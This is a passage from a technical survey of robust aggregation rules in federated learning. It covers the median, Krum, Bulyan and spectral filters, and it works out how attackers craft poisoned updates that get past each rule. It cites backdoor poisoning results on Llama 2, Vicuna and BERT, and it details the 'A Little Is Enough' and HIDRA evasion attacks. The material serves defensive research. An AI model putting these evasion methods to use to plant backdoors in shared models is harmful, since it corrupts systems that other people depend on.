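Honest participants can also poison a shared model without knowing it. Zhao and colleagues studied ten honest participants who unknowingly trained on poisoned public data. The backdoor's trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a meaningless string such as "tq". When 10% of every participant's examples were poisoned, the backdoors worked 93% to 99.5% of the time on Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B after 100 rounds. When 2% were poisoned, they still worked more than 70% of the time. But when only one participant had poisoned data, at 10% of its examples, the backdoor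 worked less than 1% of the time.

Their tests show a more limited failure than their conclusion that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective against this threat. Two defences that look for unusual updates kept the backdoor's success near zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data. Beyond that point, the poisoned updates were the majority, so they no longer stood out as unusual.

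## Medians, trimmed means and distance-based rules

Norm clipping shortens a suspicious update but still includes it in the average. Robust averaging rules replace the mean with a calculation that a minority of participants can't move arbitrarily far. Five widely used rules are the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan. They stop crude attacks, such as sending enormous numbers, but attackers who stay close to the honest updates can still shift the result. If the spread of honest updates in each coordinate stays the same, this shift grows with √d, where d is the number of model parameters.

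Let K be the number of participants in a round and f the number of malicious ones, so that ε = f/K. Let σ be the standard deviation of one coordinate across the honest updates. The rules below count every participant equally, however much data it holds.

### The median and the trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server lists the K values it received for that parameter and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. It drops the largest and smallest values, a share β at each end, and averages the rest:

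trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β)K)

Suppose four honest participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and an attacker sends 50. The honest values average 1.05, but the mean of all five is 10.84. The median is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean with β = 0.2, which drops the lowest and highest values and averages the other three.

Both rules tolerate any share of malicious clients below one half, but the trimmed mean needs β to be at least ε, so the server has to guess an upper limit on the number of attackers. Sorting K numbers for each of d parameters takes little more computation than averaging them. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes both rules as simple and fast. It says they perform well in low dimensions, but their error grows faster with d than necessary.

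### Where the factor √d comes from

Suppose the honest values of a coordinate follow a Gaussian distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, and a fifth of the participants send a huge positive number. Half of all the values lie below the median, and all of those are honest, so the median is the point with 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of the honest values below it, which is 0.32σ. Sending a larger number doesn't move the median further.

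A shift of 0.32σ in one parameter is harmless, but the attackers can cause one in every parameter and choose its sign each time. The total length of the error is

√(d · (0.32σ)²) = 0.32σ√d

which is about 1σ at d = 10 and 320σ at d = 1,000,000.

The trimmed mean does slightly worse here. With β = 0.2, the server discards every false value, but it also discards an equal number of honest values from the other end. The remaining honest values average 0.42σ, which gives a Euclidean norm of 420σ at d = 1,000,000.

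Each update is noisy, so even the mean of only the honest updates differs from the true average. With H honest participants, this sampling error is about σ√(d/H), which also grows with √d. The table compares this error with the median's shift when a fifth of the participants are malicious.

| Participants | Honest mean's error, d = 10 | Median's shift, d = 10 | Honest mean's error, d = 1,000,000 | Median's shift, d = 1,000,000 |
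|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1σ | 1.0σ | 354σ | 320σ |
| 100 | 0.35σ | 1.0σ | 112σ | 320σ |
| 5,000 | 0.05σ | 1.0σ | 16σ | 320σ |

In a group of ten hospitals, the attack adds an error about as large as the ordinary noise. Among 5,000 phones, the added error is 20 times as large as the noise. This ratio depends on the number of participants but not on d, because a larger model increases both errors by the same factor. The noise changes direction from round to round, while attackers can keep pushing the model in the same direction.

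When the coordinates have different spreads, the median's shift is 0.32 times the square root of their total variance. Adding parameters therefore increases the error only if it increases the total variance.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, show that for Gaussian updates no rule can guarantee an error below the order of

σ · (ε + √(d/K))

With 100 participants, a fifth of them malicious, and a million parameters, the attackers' term is 0.2σ and the sampling term is 100σ. The sampling term has to grow with √d, but the attackers' term doesn't have to. The median's 320σ is far above 0.2σ, and filtering along the direction of largest variance aims to close this gap.

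### The geometric median

The geometric median looks at whole updates instead of single coordinates. It is the point y with the smallest total distance to the updates x_i:

geometric median = the y that minimises Σ_i ‖y − x_i‖

Each update in effect pulls y towards itself with the same force, however far away it is, and y settles where the pulls balance. The rule therefore tolerates any malicious share below one half. The server can approximate y by repeated reweighted averaging, using computation roughly proportional to K·d.

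The √d arises because honest updates lie far from their own average, about 1,000σ at d = 1,000,000, each in a different direction. When attackers pull y away from that average, the honest updates pull mostly sideways, in directions that cancel, and only a small part of each pull points back. If a fifth of the participants pull one way, the honest updates balance the attackers' pull only when y has moved about 258σ, or 0.26σ√d in general.

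An older variant first divides the participants into groups, averages each group and takes the geometric median of the averages. To keep most groups free of attackers, the server needs more than 2f groups, so each contains fewer than 1/(2ε) participants. A clean group's average then has an error of about σ√(2εd), and the standard proof shows only that the result is about as accurate as one such group. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, list a rate of this form for the method and call it suboptimal. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for participants who may send anything at all.)

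### Krum and the hidden coordinate

A server could instead pick one of the updates it received, assuming that honest ones lie close together. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, first consider choosing the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Two colluding attackers can defeat this rule. Suppose eight honest participants send values near 0, one attacker sends 900 and the other sends 100. The mean of all ten is about 100, and the mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks the second attacker's value. The sum for that value is about 720,000, compared with about 820,000 for an honest value.

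Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant updates:

1. For each update, the server finds the K − f − 2 other updates nearest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to these neighbours, which gives the update's score.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

In the example, Krum scores each update against its six nearest neighbours. An honest value scores about 0, while the attacker's 100 scores 60,000. Krum requires K to be greater than 2f + 2, so it tolerates attacks from nearly half the participants. Comparing all pairs takes on the order of K²·d operations, which is manageable for ten hospitals but demanding for thousands of phones.

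Krum loses the benefit of averaging because it outputs only one participant's update. Even without attackers, that update is about σ√d from the true gradient. At d = 1,000,000 this distance is 1,000σ, while the mean of 80 honest updates would be off by 112σ. Blanchard and colleagues also discuss repeating the selection to use several participants' updates.

They prove that Krum points in roughly the right direction on average, provided that

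η · σ√d < ‖g‖

where g is the true gradient and η depends on K and f. With 100 participants and 20 attackers, η is about 36, so the gradient has to be 36 times as long as the noise in a typical honest update. More local data reduces σ, but the gradient also shrinks as training approaches its goal. The condition is probably stricter than necessary, since the formula gives η = 14 even with no attackers at all.

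A more practical weakness is that Krum scores an update only by its distance from others. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) exploits this with the kind of false update shown in the first section, equal to the honest average except for a large error c in one coordinate. Its squared distance from an honest update is about dσ² + c², compared with about 2dσ² between two honest updates, so Krum scores it as typical if c is less than σ√d.

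At d = 1,000,000, this lets an attacker move one parameter by up to 1,000 times its normal spread, σ. If 20 of 100 participants send the same false update, each has 19 neighbours at distance zero, and the limit rises to about 1,280σ. The coordinate-wise median blocks this particular attack because it is computed separately for each parameter and allows the altered one to shift by only 0.32σ.

### Bulyan's two steps

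El Mhamdi and colleagues' answer, Bulyan, combines selection by distance with a check on each coordinate:

1. The server runs Krum, sets the chosen update aside, and runs Krum again on the rest until it has chosen K − 2f updates.
2. For each coordinate, it finds the median of the chosen values and averages the K − 4f values closest to that median.

An update with one huge coordinate may pass Bulyan's first step, but the second step drops that value because it is far from the median. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 participants to tolerate f malicious ones, so just under a quarter can be malicious. It again takes on the order of K²·d operations.

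The two steps discard much of the information from honest participants. With 51 participants and 12 attackers, the server chooses 27 updates and averages only three values per coordinate. If Krum chooses all 12 false updates, the attackers' share also rises, from 24% of the original 51 updates to 44% of the 27 chosen.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Bulyan limits the attackers' influence on each coordinate to the order of 1/√d, so the total error over all d coordinates doesn't grow with d. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, object that this result depends on treating the typical distance between two honest updates as a constant, while the analysis of Krum lets that distance grow with √d. Under the same assumption as Krum, Bulyan's bound on each coordinate is about one σ, and its total error also grows with √d.

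*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the same condition and the same factor η for Bulyan run on top of Krum as for Krum alone. Chang and colleagues list a smaller error for Bulyan (σ√d) than for Krum (σK√d), but both errors grow with the square root of the dimension d.

### A small shift in every coordinate

Bulyan's second step looks for large changes to single parameters. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, change every parameter slightly instead. The attackers first train honestly and use their own updates to estimate the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of each parameter j. They don't need to see anyone else's data. Then they all send

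μ_j + z·σ_j

for every parameter, with the same z.

To choose z, the attackers work out how many honest values must lie further from the mean than their own for them to control the median. With 50 participants, 24 of them malicious, a majority is 26, so they need two such values. Two out of 50 is 4%, and 4% of a Gaussian lies above 1.75σ, so Baruch and colleagues set z to 1.75. (Only 26 participants are honest, and two out of 26 would give a more cautious 1.43.) With z chosen this way, the median falls at or near the attackers' value.

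The same update deceives Krum. At d = 1,000,000, two honest updates lie about √2 × 1,000σ = 1,414σ apart. Now let an attacker send the honest average shifted by 0.3σ in every coordinate. Its squared distance from an honest update is the honest noise plus the shift:

dσ² + d·(0.3σ)² = 1.09dσ²

The distance is therefore about 1,044σ, and Krum selects the false update over any honest one. If the attackers estimate the average from 12 honest updates of their own, the noise in their estimate raises the distance only to about 1,083σ.

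The comparison between 1.09 and 2 is the same at any d, but the outcome becomes nearly certain as d grows. The distance between two honest updates varies by only about 1σ around its typical value. At d = 10 the typical distance is about 4.5σ, so an honest update near the middle of the group sometimes beats the false one. At d = 1,000,000, no honest pair will be anywhere near as close as 1,044σ.

Krum's choice is good by distance alone, since the false update is only 300σ from the honest average, while every honest update is about 1,000σ from it. The attackers gain by choosing the direction of the error and repeating it every round. Because Krum selects updates only by distance, they can also divide the error among the parameters however they like. If 20 of 100 participants are attackers, they can shift one parameter by 1,280σ or each of a million parameters by 1.28σ, which is the same total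 distance.

Bulyan can do worse than a plain median against this attack. Suppose 20 of 100 participants are malicious and all send a shift of 0.67σ. Krum selects all 20 false updates along with 40 honest ones. In each coordinate, about ten of the 40 honest values lie above 0.67σ, so the median of these 60 updates is the attackers' value. Bulyan then averages the 20 values closest to that median, which are the 20 false ones. The result is off by 0.67σ in every coordinate, twice as far as the attackers could move the median of all 100 updates.

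The table gives the error that 20 attackers out of 100 can cause at d = 1,000,000 with independent Gaussian coordinates, ignoring sampling noise. Running times omit logarithmic factors.

| Rule | Attackers it tolerates | Cost | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Fewer than K/2 | K·d | 320σ |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.2 | Up to βK | K·d | 420σ |
| Geometric median | Fewer than K/2 | K·d | 260σ |
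| Krum | Fewer than (K − 2)/2 | K²·d | 1,280σ |
| Bulyan with Krum | Up to (K − 3)/4 | K²·d | At least 670σ |

Baruch and colleagues applied such shifts to every participant's parameters to measure the damage. The accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network with about a million parameters fell from 59.6% to 28.4% with a shift of 0.5σ, and to 20.9% with 1σ. A digit-recognition network was less sensitive, and its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 82.4% with 1σ. Baruch and colleagues suggest that honest participants' parameters differ less on an easy task, which makes σ smaller and leaves attackers less room to shift the parameters.

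In tests by Baruch and colleagues, a plain mean resisted this attack better than Krum, Bulyan or the trimmed mean, because it dilutes the shift. If 24% of participants shift their updates by 1.5σ, the mean moves by only 0.36σ. But the server can't rely on plain averaging, because it lets a single participant replace the model. Baruch and colleagues point out that the attackers could assign one member to replace the model and let the others attack the robust rules.

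Attackers can also plant a backdoor while staying within the allowed range. They train on backdoor examples, with a penalty for moving parameters far from the honest average, and then clip every parameter to within z·σ_j of that average. With z = 0.2 and 12 of 51 participants malicious, the model gave the attackers' chosen label to a particular image more than 95% of the time.

### Why papers print different rates

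Chang and colleagues give the median's error as σε√d. Yin and colleagues' theorem has a term proportional to ε with no separate √d factor. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, list √(εd) · √‖Σ‖, where ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance.

Part of the disagreement is only notation. Yin and colleagues multiply ε by V, where V² bounds the variance summed over all coordinates. If each coordinate has variance σ², then V is σ√d, and their term becomes σε√d. V grows with √d in one of their examples, a linear regression. Choudhary and colleagues use the largest variance in any single direction, which stays at σ² when the coordinates are independent, so √d has to appear as a separate factor.

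The difference between ε and √ε is real and comes from different assumptions about how the honest values are distributed. Gaussian values are densely packed near the middle, so attackers who make up 1% of participants can move the median by only about 0.013σ. Suppose instead that 99% of honest values are 0 and 1% are 10. The standard deviation is about 1 and the mean is 0.1, but the median and a trimmed mean that drops 1% at each end are both 0. Both miss the mean by about 0.1σ, which is √ε·σ for ε = 0.01, even without an attack. With a million independent coordinates of this kind, the total error is 100σ, compared with 13σ in the Gaussian case.

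If only 1% of phone users type a word, most participants would leave its embedding unchanged and a few would change it a lot. The median update would then be zero, so the model wouldn't learn the word.

To exclude such cases, Yin and colleagues assume limited skewness for the median and exponentially rare extreme values for the trimmed mean. They argue that many learning problems meet these conditions. An update averages over many examples, which makes it more nearly Gaussian, and the median's error from skewness is inversely proportional to the amount of data each participant holds. Zhu and colleagues consider the conditions hard to verify and unlikely to hold in practice. They assume only that the largest variance is bounded. The median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median then all have a worst-case error of at least the order of σ√(εd).

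For the median, bounded variance doesn't guarantee an error this small. If 51% of honest values are 0 and 49% are 2, the median differs from the mean by nearly one standard deviation without any attack. The √(εd) rate that some papers give for the median's maximum error therefore needs an extra condition on skewness.

The choice matters more when the malicious share is small. If a fifth of participants are malicious, ε is 0.2 and √ε is 0.45. If one phone among 5,000 is malicious and the model has a million parameters, the Gaussian calculation gives a total shift of 0.25σ, while √(εd) gives 14σ.

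Some rates contain an extra factor of √d that comes from the method of proof. Yin and colleagues' bound for the trimmed mean is proportional to d, whereas the direct calculation for Gaussian updates gives 0.42σ√d. In their analysis, participants reuse the same data in every round, so attackers could steer the model towards parameters for which those data are misleading. The proof therefore has to cover all parameter values at once. Zhu and colleagues note that analyses which assume fresh data in each round avoid this factor.

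The same precaution limits where the median's guarantee applies. The guarantee holds only if √(d/K), multiplied by a factor that is larger than 1 in any realistic case, stays below one half, so a model with a million parameters would need more than four million participants in every round.

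## Filtering along the direction of largest variance

In the attack that shifts every parameter by 0.3σ, no single parameter looks wrong. If 20 of 100 participants send the shifted update, the shift adds only 0.014σ² to the variance of each parameter, which is normally σ². But together the shifts form one displacement in d-dimensional space. With a million parameters, this displacement is 300σ long and adds 14,400σ² to the variance along its direction, which is also normally σ². The server doesn't know this direction in advance, so it has to search for it.

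### How a shifted mean raises the variance

Suppose malicious updates, a share ε of the total, move the mean by a distance δ. On average they must then lie at least δ/ε from the honest mean in the direction of the move. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, point out that this adds at least

ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance in that direction. In the example the mean moves by 60σ, and the formula gives 18,000σ². (The earlier figure of 14,400σ² is lower because the server has to measure variance from the shifted mean.)

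Conversely, if the updates don't vary unusually in any direction, the malicious ones can't have moved the mean far. If the largest variance exceeds its honest level by λ, they can have moved the mean by at most a distance of order √(ελ), plus a small term for the spread of the honest updates.

Filtering along the direction of largest variance avoids a weakness of Krum and other rules that judge updates by distance, which is that they can't separate a false update from an honest one that is just as far away. Diakonikolas and Kane observe that the server doesn't need to find every false update, because the effects of false updates that point in unrelated directions mostly cancel. False updates that point in a similar direction create a large variance along it.

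An older rule, the Tukey median, also considers every direction and picks a point close to the median of the updates along each one. It is about as accurate as any rule can be on Gaussian data, but no known method computes it quickly when d is large. The first methods that were both fast and accurate appeared in 2016.

### The filter step by step

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, developed one of these methods into a usable filter:

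1. The server computes the mean of the updates and finds the direction v along which they vary most.
2. If the variance along v is below a threshold, the server returns the mean and stops. The threshold in their main theorem for general data is nine times the honest updates' largest variance, ‖Σ‖.
3. Otherwise, it measures how far each update lies from the mean along v, removes those beyond a cut-off and goes back to step 1.

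The server can't avoid removing some honest updates. When the data isn't assumed to be Gaussian, it sets the cut-off at a random fraction of the largest distance, with higher values more likely. On average, this removes more malicious updates than honest ones, so malicious updates make up a smaller share of those that remain.

Repeating the filtering step matters because attackers can use several directions. Choudhary and colleagues demonstrate this against DnC, a defence that computes the leading direction only once. One attacker sends an extreme update as a decoy, and the others send smaller shifts at right angles to it. DnC removes the decoy and averages the rest. A filter that recomputed the direction would detect the second group on its next pass.

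Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on artificial data with 100 to 400 dimensions, 10% of it false. The filter's error was almost the same as that of the mean of the honest data alone, while the geometric median's error grew with the dimension. They had to tune the cut-offs first, because a direct implementation often removed nothing. They used 1,000 data points per dimension, or 400,000 points for 400 dimensions. Federated learning usually has far fewer data points than dimensions, with perhaps 100 participants and a million parameters.

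In another test, Diakonikolas and colleagues added false points to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. They report that the filter removed most of the false points but also data from some real people, mainly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey. A hospital with unusual patients could lose its influence on a shared model in the same way.

### The √ε bound and the participants it needs

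The main theorem for general data assumes only that the honest updates have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. The filter's result then lies within a constant times

σ√ε

of the true mean, with probability 9/10. Unlike the errors of the median and the other simple rules, this bound has no factor of √d. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) later proved a much better guarantee on the probability of failure for the same filter, which matters when a server runs it in thousands of rounds.

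No rule can improve on √ε without further assumptions. In the earlier example, where 99% of honest values were 0 and 1% were 10, attackers who can replace 1% of the values can turn every 10 into a 0. The resulting data contain no sign that the true mean was about 0.1σ. For Gaussian updates, the lower limit is of order ε, and a version of the filter comes within a logarithmic factor of it.

The dimension reappears in the number of participants. The theorem requires K to be of order

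(d/ε) · log d

Most of this requirement comes from sampling error in the honest participants' mean, which is about σ√(d/K) and falls to σ√ε only when K reaches d/ε. With a million parameters and ε = 0.2, d/ε is 5 million participants, and the logarithm raises the requirement to about 69 million. If we ignore the theorem's unstated constant, 100 participants are enough for about nine parameters. Chang and colleagues instead apply the filter to shared predictions, which can be much shorter than a list of parameters.

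The filter also needs an honest majority. Zhao and Wan propose a variant for servers that face a malicious majority but hold a small clean dataset. It removes updates until only a few directions still have a large variance. It then uses the mean of the clean data in those directions and the mean of the remaining updates in all others. Estimating the gradient in a few directions takes far less clean data than estimating the full gradient.

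The clean data must stay secret. An attacker who knew their mean could replace half of the honest updates with mirror images across that mean, and the server could not tell which half was real.

### HIDRA, an attack on filters that work in chunks

The filter requires the leading direction of the covariance matrix, a d-by-d table of how each pair of parameters varies together. For a model with 1.7 million parameters, this table has nearly 3 trillion entries. Zhu and colleagues, who adapted the filter to federated learning, therefore split each update into chunks of 1,000 parameters and filtered each chunk separately.

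Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack called HIDRA for this arrangement. Within one chunk, the attackers all send the same false values, which lie opposite the honest mean. They choose the distance so that the largest variance comes out just at the server's threshold, ξ. If the honest variance in that direction is σ², the distance from the honest mean is

√((ξ − σ²) / (ε² + ε(1 − ε)²))

In the tests, the server used a threshold of √20, or about 4.5, times its estimate of the honest variance. With ε = 0.2, the formula puts the false values about 4.5σ from the honest mean, which moves the average by 0.91σ. The filter removes nothing because the variance never exceeds the threshold. In a single chunk, this bias is still of order √ε, so the theoretical bound can't be much tighter.

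The attackers can do the same in every chunk. The errors in different chunks are at right angles, so c equal errors combine to √c times the error of one. A model of 1.7 million parameters has 1,700 chunks, so the total bias is about 41 times that of one chunk. With a fixed chunk size, the bias therefore grows with √d again.

The experiments used small image classifiers and 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. All participants had similar data and made five training passes over it per round. In the full-knowledge setting, the attackers saw every honest update. In the partial-knowledge setting, they saw only the updates their own 20 participants would have sent if they had trained honestly.

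| Data | Parameters | Accuracy lost, full knowledge | Accuracy lost, partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 320,000 | 87 points | 86 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothes | 320,000 | 70 points | 65 points |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.7 million | 62 points | 26 points |

On MNIST, accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, slightly worse than random guessing among ten digits. Earlier attacks lowered accuracy by less than 5 points against the same filter. The measured bias in the tenth round closely followed the predicted growth with √d. With a smaller share of malicious participants, 5%, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST still fell by 74 points. On CIFAR-10, it fell by only a little over 20 points even with 10% malicious.

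The filter in these tests used the same fixed threshold for every chunk, which let attackers deviate more in chunks where honest updates varied less than the server assumed. Separate thresholds for each chunk would reduce this effect, but each would still have to exceed the honest variance by some factor. HIDRA isn't stealthy, and Choudhary and colleagues say a defence built specifically against it could recognise its pattern.

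### Whether cost forces the server to use chunks

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the weakness is fundamental, because the time needed to compute the leading direction exactly grows with the cube of the number of parameters. They estimate that the computation takes 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. With cubic growth, it would take about 23 years for 1.7 million parameters.

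But the cubic cost applies only if the server builds the d-by-d table. With far fewer participants than parameters, a much smaller table gives the same answer. Write the updates, after subtracting their mean, as the K rows of a matrix Z. The covariance matrix is ZᵀZ/K. The server can instead compute ZZᵀ, which has only K rows and K columns and holds the inner product of every pair of updates. If a is a leading eigenvector of this small matrix, with eigenvalue λ, then

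ZᵀZ(Zᵀa) = Zᵀ(ZZᵀa) = λ · Zᵀa

so Zᵀa is the direction the server wants.

Take three updates that have become (2, 0, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0) after subtraction of the mean. Their inner products form this table:

| | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update 1 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Update 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Update 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The table's leading eigenvector is proportional to (2, −1, −1). Adding up the updates with these weights gives (6, 0, 0, 0), so the updates vary most along the first parameter. The table would still be three by three if each update had a million entries.

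This takes about K²d multiplications, the same order as Krum. For 100 participants and 1.7 million parameters, that is 17 billion multiplications, which take an ordinary processor a few seconds. The result is exact, and the server only has to compute the table once. When it removes an update, it can delete the corresponding row and column and adjust for the new mean. With 5,000 phones instead of 100, computing the table takes 2,500 times as many multiplications.

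Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that approximate methods take about K²d steps. They also prove that, for a certain family of inputs, a rule with the √ε bound can't take much less computation than finding the leading direction. When K is small, finding that direction takes little computation, so the proof doesn't imply that the rule is slow. HIDRA therefore defeats the filter as Zhu and colleagues implemented it, but at the scale of the experiments the server didn't need to use chunks.

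Other researchers had also proposed methods whose computation grows roughly in proportion to K·d, but Choudhary and colleagues consider them impractical. One requires solving an optimisation problem for which they know of no efficient solver at large d, and its computation includes a factor of 1/ε⁶, which is 15,625 at ε = 0.2. They say another requires the server to know how many directions the attackers have corrupted.

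### RandEigen

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, propose a filter that works on whole updates and needs no threshold. Two of them had also worked on HIDRA. Their method, RandEigen, has four steps:

1. The server multiplies every update by the same random matrix, which shortens it to about 100 · ln(d) numbers. For a model with 262,000 parameters, that is about 1,250. Distances between updates change by only about 10%, with high probability.
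2. It finds the leading direction of the shortened updates by power iteration. It starts from a random vector and multiplies it by the covariance matrix over and over. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, five multiplications increase the first component 1,024 times as much as the second.
3. It removes each update with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean along this direction. The furthest one always goes.
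4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the largest variance stops changing, then averages the original, full-length versions of the updates that remain. It also stops after 2εK passes, or when fewer than (1 − 5ε)K updates are left.

The third step can also remove honest updates. Suppose 20 of 100 participants send the same distant update. The overall mean then lies a fifth of the way towards them, so the honest updates are a quarter as far from it as the malicious ones. The filter removes all 20 malicious updates and, on average, 20 of the 80 honest ones. Diakonikolas and colleagues reduce this loss by measuring distances along the direction from the median instead of the mean.

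In tests by Lee and colleagues on small image classifiers, RandEigen took 2 to 3 seconds per round, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for filters with chunks of 1,000. It was more than 300 times faster when the older filter handled about 9,000 dimensions at once. These comparisons are with filters that build a full covariance matrix for each chunk. The K-by-K table is exact, and with 100 participants it needs about a twelfth as many multiplications as the random projection alone. Projection needs fewer multiplications than the table only when there are more participants than numbers in a shortened update.

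The timings for language models are doubtful. Several of the times that Lee and colleagues report for the older filters on BERT match those on the image classifiers to a hundredth of a second, although BERT has about 500 times as many parameters.

The following table shows accuracy under HIDRA with 20% of participants malicious. The image tests had 100 participants and the BERT test had 20.

| Model and data | RandEigen, no attack | RandEigen | Filter in chunks | Plain mean |
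|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, MNIST | 94.5% | 93.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Image classifier, Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 76.8% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| BERT, sentiment of sentences | 92.5% | 92.7% | 43.7% | 44.8% |

RandEigen also protected against backdoors. One attack that hides a trigger in BERT's word embeddings succeeded 100% of the time under plain averaging and 6.6% of the time under RandEigen, though the older filters did about as well. According to Lee and colleagues, the protection works until about a third of participants are malicious.

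HIDRA is an easy test for RandEigen because it targets chunks and fixed thresholds, and RandEigen uses neither. HIDRA's small shifts in all the chunks add up to one large shift, which a filter on whole updates can detect. An attack designed to target random removal and the convergence test would better show how RandEigen performs against an attacker who knows the defence.

The theory assumes that at most a twelfth of the participants are malicious, or eight out of 100, but the main tests had 20%. At 20%, the safeguard against removing too many updates disappears, because (1 − 5ε)K is zero.

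The proven bound on the bias is β√‖Σ‖, on average over the filter's random choices, with

β = √20 · (2/ε + 2)

This bound doesn't contain d, but it gets worse as the proportion of attackers falls. β is 116 when a twelfth of participants are malicious, 188 at 5% and 903 at 1%. This happens because one step in the proof treats any update within a distance of order 1/ε from the honest mean as harmless. Lee and colleagues describe the result in their appendix as a bound of order √ε, but the theorem they prove there has a factor of order 1/ε.

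Comparing β with the coordinate-wise median shows how loose the bound is. If a twelfth of participants are malicious and the honest updates are independent Gaussians, attackers can move the median by 0.114σ per parameter, or 0.114σ√d in total. This shift reaches 116σ only at about a million parameters, so for smaller models RandEigen's guarantee is weaker than what the median achieves on such data. The filter may well do much better than its guarantee, as it did in the experiments.

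### What "dimension-independent" leaves out

All these bounds are multiples of √‖Σ‖, the standard deviation of the honest updates in the direction where they vary most. Diakonikolas et al. use the variance of the distribution that the honest updates come from, while Choudhary et al. and Lee et al. use the variance measured among the honest updates of one round. These two variances are very different when there are few participants and many parameters.

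Suppose that 100 honest participants send updates with independent noise of variance 1 in each of a million parameters. The true variance is 1 in every direction. Each update has a squared length of about 1,000,000, so it alone contributes about 1,000,000/100 = 10,000 to the average squared distance along its own direction. A server that searches for the direction of largest variance will find a variance of about 10,000, even though nobody is attacking. In general, with d parameters and K participants, this value is at least about d/K.

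A filter with a threshold of 9 would treat these honest updates as an attack and remove nearly all of them. If the server bases the threshold on measurements from honest rounds, it has to allow a variance of 10,000 or more. The bound √ε · √‖Σ‖ then becomes √(εd/K), which again grows in proportion to √d. Choudhary and colleagues say that ‖Σ‖ may depend on d, and a term of order d/K appears in one of their proofs, but they mostly treat ‖Σ‖ as a constant.

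This also makes the shift of 0.3σ per parameter harder to detect. Along its own direction, it stands out clearly against a variance of σ². But if the server has to search for the direction, the attack produces a largest variance of about 16,000σ², compared with 10,000σ² from honest noise, so a threshold of √20 times the honest level would let it through. A shift of 0.2σ per parameter, which moves the mean by 40σ, would produce a variance below the honest level.

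The next table applies Choudhary and colleagues' formula to this kind of noise, with a million parameters, a fifth of participants malicious and a threshold of √20 times the largest variance among honest updates. These figures are calculated for an idealised case, not measured, and don't appear in any of the papers.

| | 100 participants | 5,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of the median | 320σ | 320σ |
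| Bias of the filter in chunks of 1,000 | 120σ | 42σ |
| Bias of the filter on whole updates | 92σ | 14σ |
| Sampling error of the honest mean | 112σ | 16σ |

The filter does much better than the median, and when applied to whole updates, its bias is slightly smaller than the sampling error present without an attack. But all the figures grow with √d if the number of participants stays the same. With 100 participants, filtering whole updates instead of chunks reduces the bias only modestly, since even a chunk of 1,000 parameters has ten times as many dimensions as there are participants. With 5,000 participants, filtering whole updates reduces the bias to a third.

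RandEigen's guarantee depends on the same quantity. It formally requires the honest updates to be "stable", meaning that removing a limited share of them changes their mean and variance only slightly. With the constants that Lee and colleagues chose, every set of updates satisfies this condition, so the theorem needs no minimum number of participants. Having fewer participants instead raises the measured variance, which loosens the bound. For 100 participants and a million parameters, this variance is about 10,000σ². If a twelfth of the participants are malicious, the bound is 116 times the square root of the variance, or 11,600σ. The median's bias on the same updates is at most about 114σ.

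Real updates may be more favourable, because much of their variance may lie in a few directions. In the earlier example of a model with a million parameters, the variance was 1 along 100 directions and 0.00001 along each of the others. The total variance is about 110 instead of a million, and 100 honest participants would produce a largest measured variance of about 4 instead of 10,000. The attack on whole updates could then bias the filter's result by about 1.8, close to the theoretical √ε guarantee. But concentrated variance also helps the median, whose bias would be about 3.3, less than twice the filter's.

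## Why a bounded error per round may not protect the model

Robust averaging rules limit how far attackers can move the aggregate in one round, but training goes on for many rounds and stops only where the aggregate is zero. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the honest gradients average μ times its distance from the best value. μ is small when the error on honest data hardly depends on the parameter. Attackers who can shift the aggregate by b in every round can make training stop at a distance of b/μ from the best value. With b = 0.1, that distance is 0.1 if μ is 1, but 100 if μ is 0.001.

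The damage in this example is finite because b is fixed. The median and similar rules have weaker guarantees because they allow an error proportional to the spread of the honest updates, and that spread can grow as the model moves away from the best one.

### Letting attackers choose the model

Hoang (2024), *The poison of dimensionality*, proves that attackers can exploit this to make training stop at any model they choose. The proof covers linear and logistic regression on d features, where logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The training data contains H honest records and P poisoned ones, and the server aggregates one gradient per record, as if each participant held a single record. The server uses either the geometric median or a clipped mean, which clips each gradient's norm before averaging.

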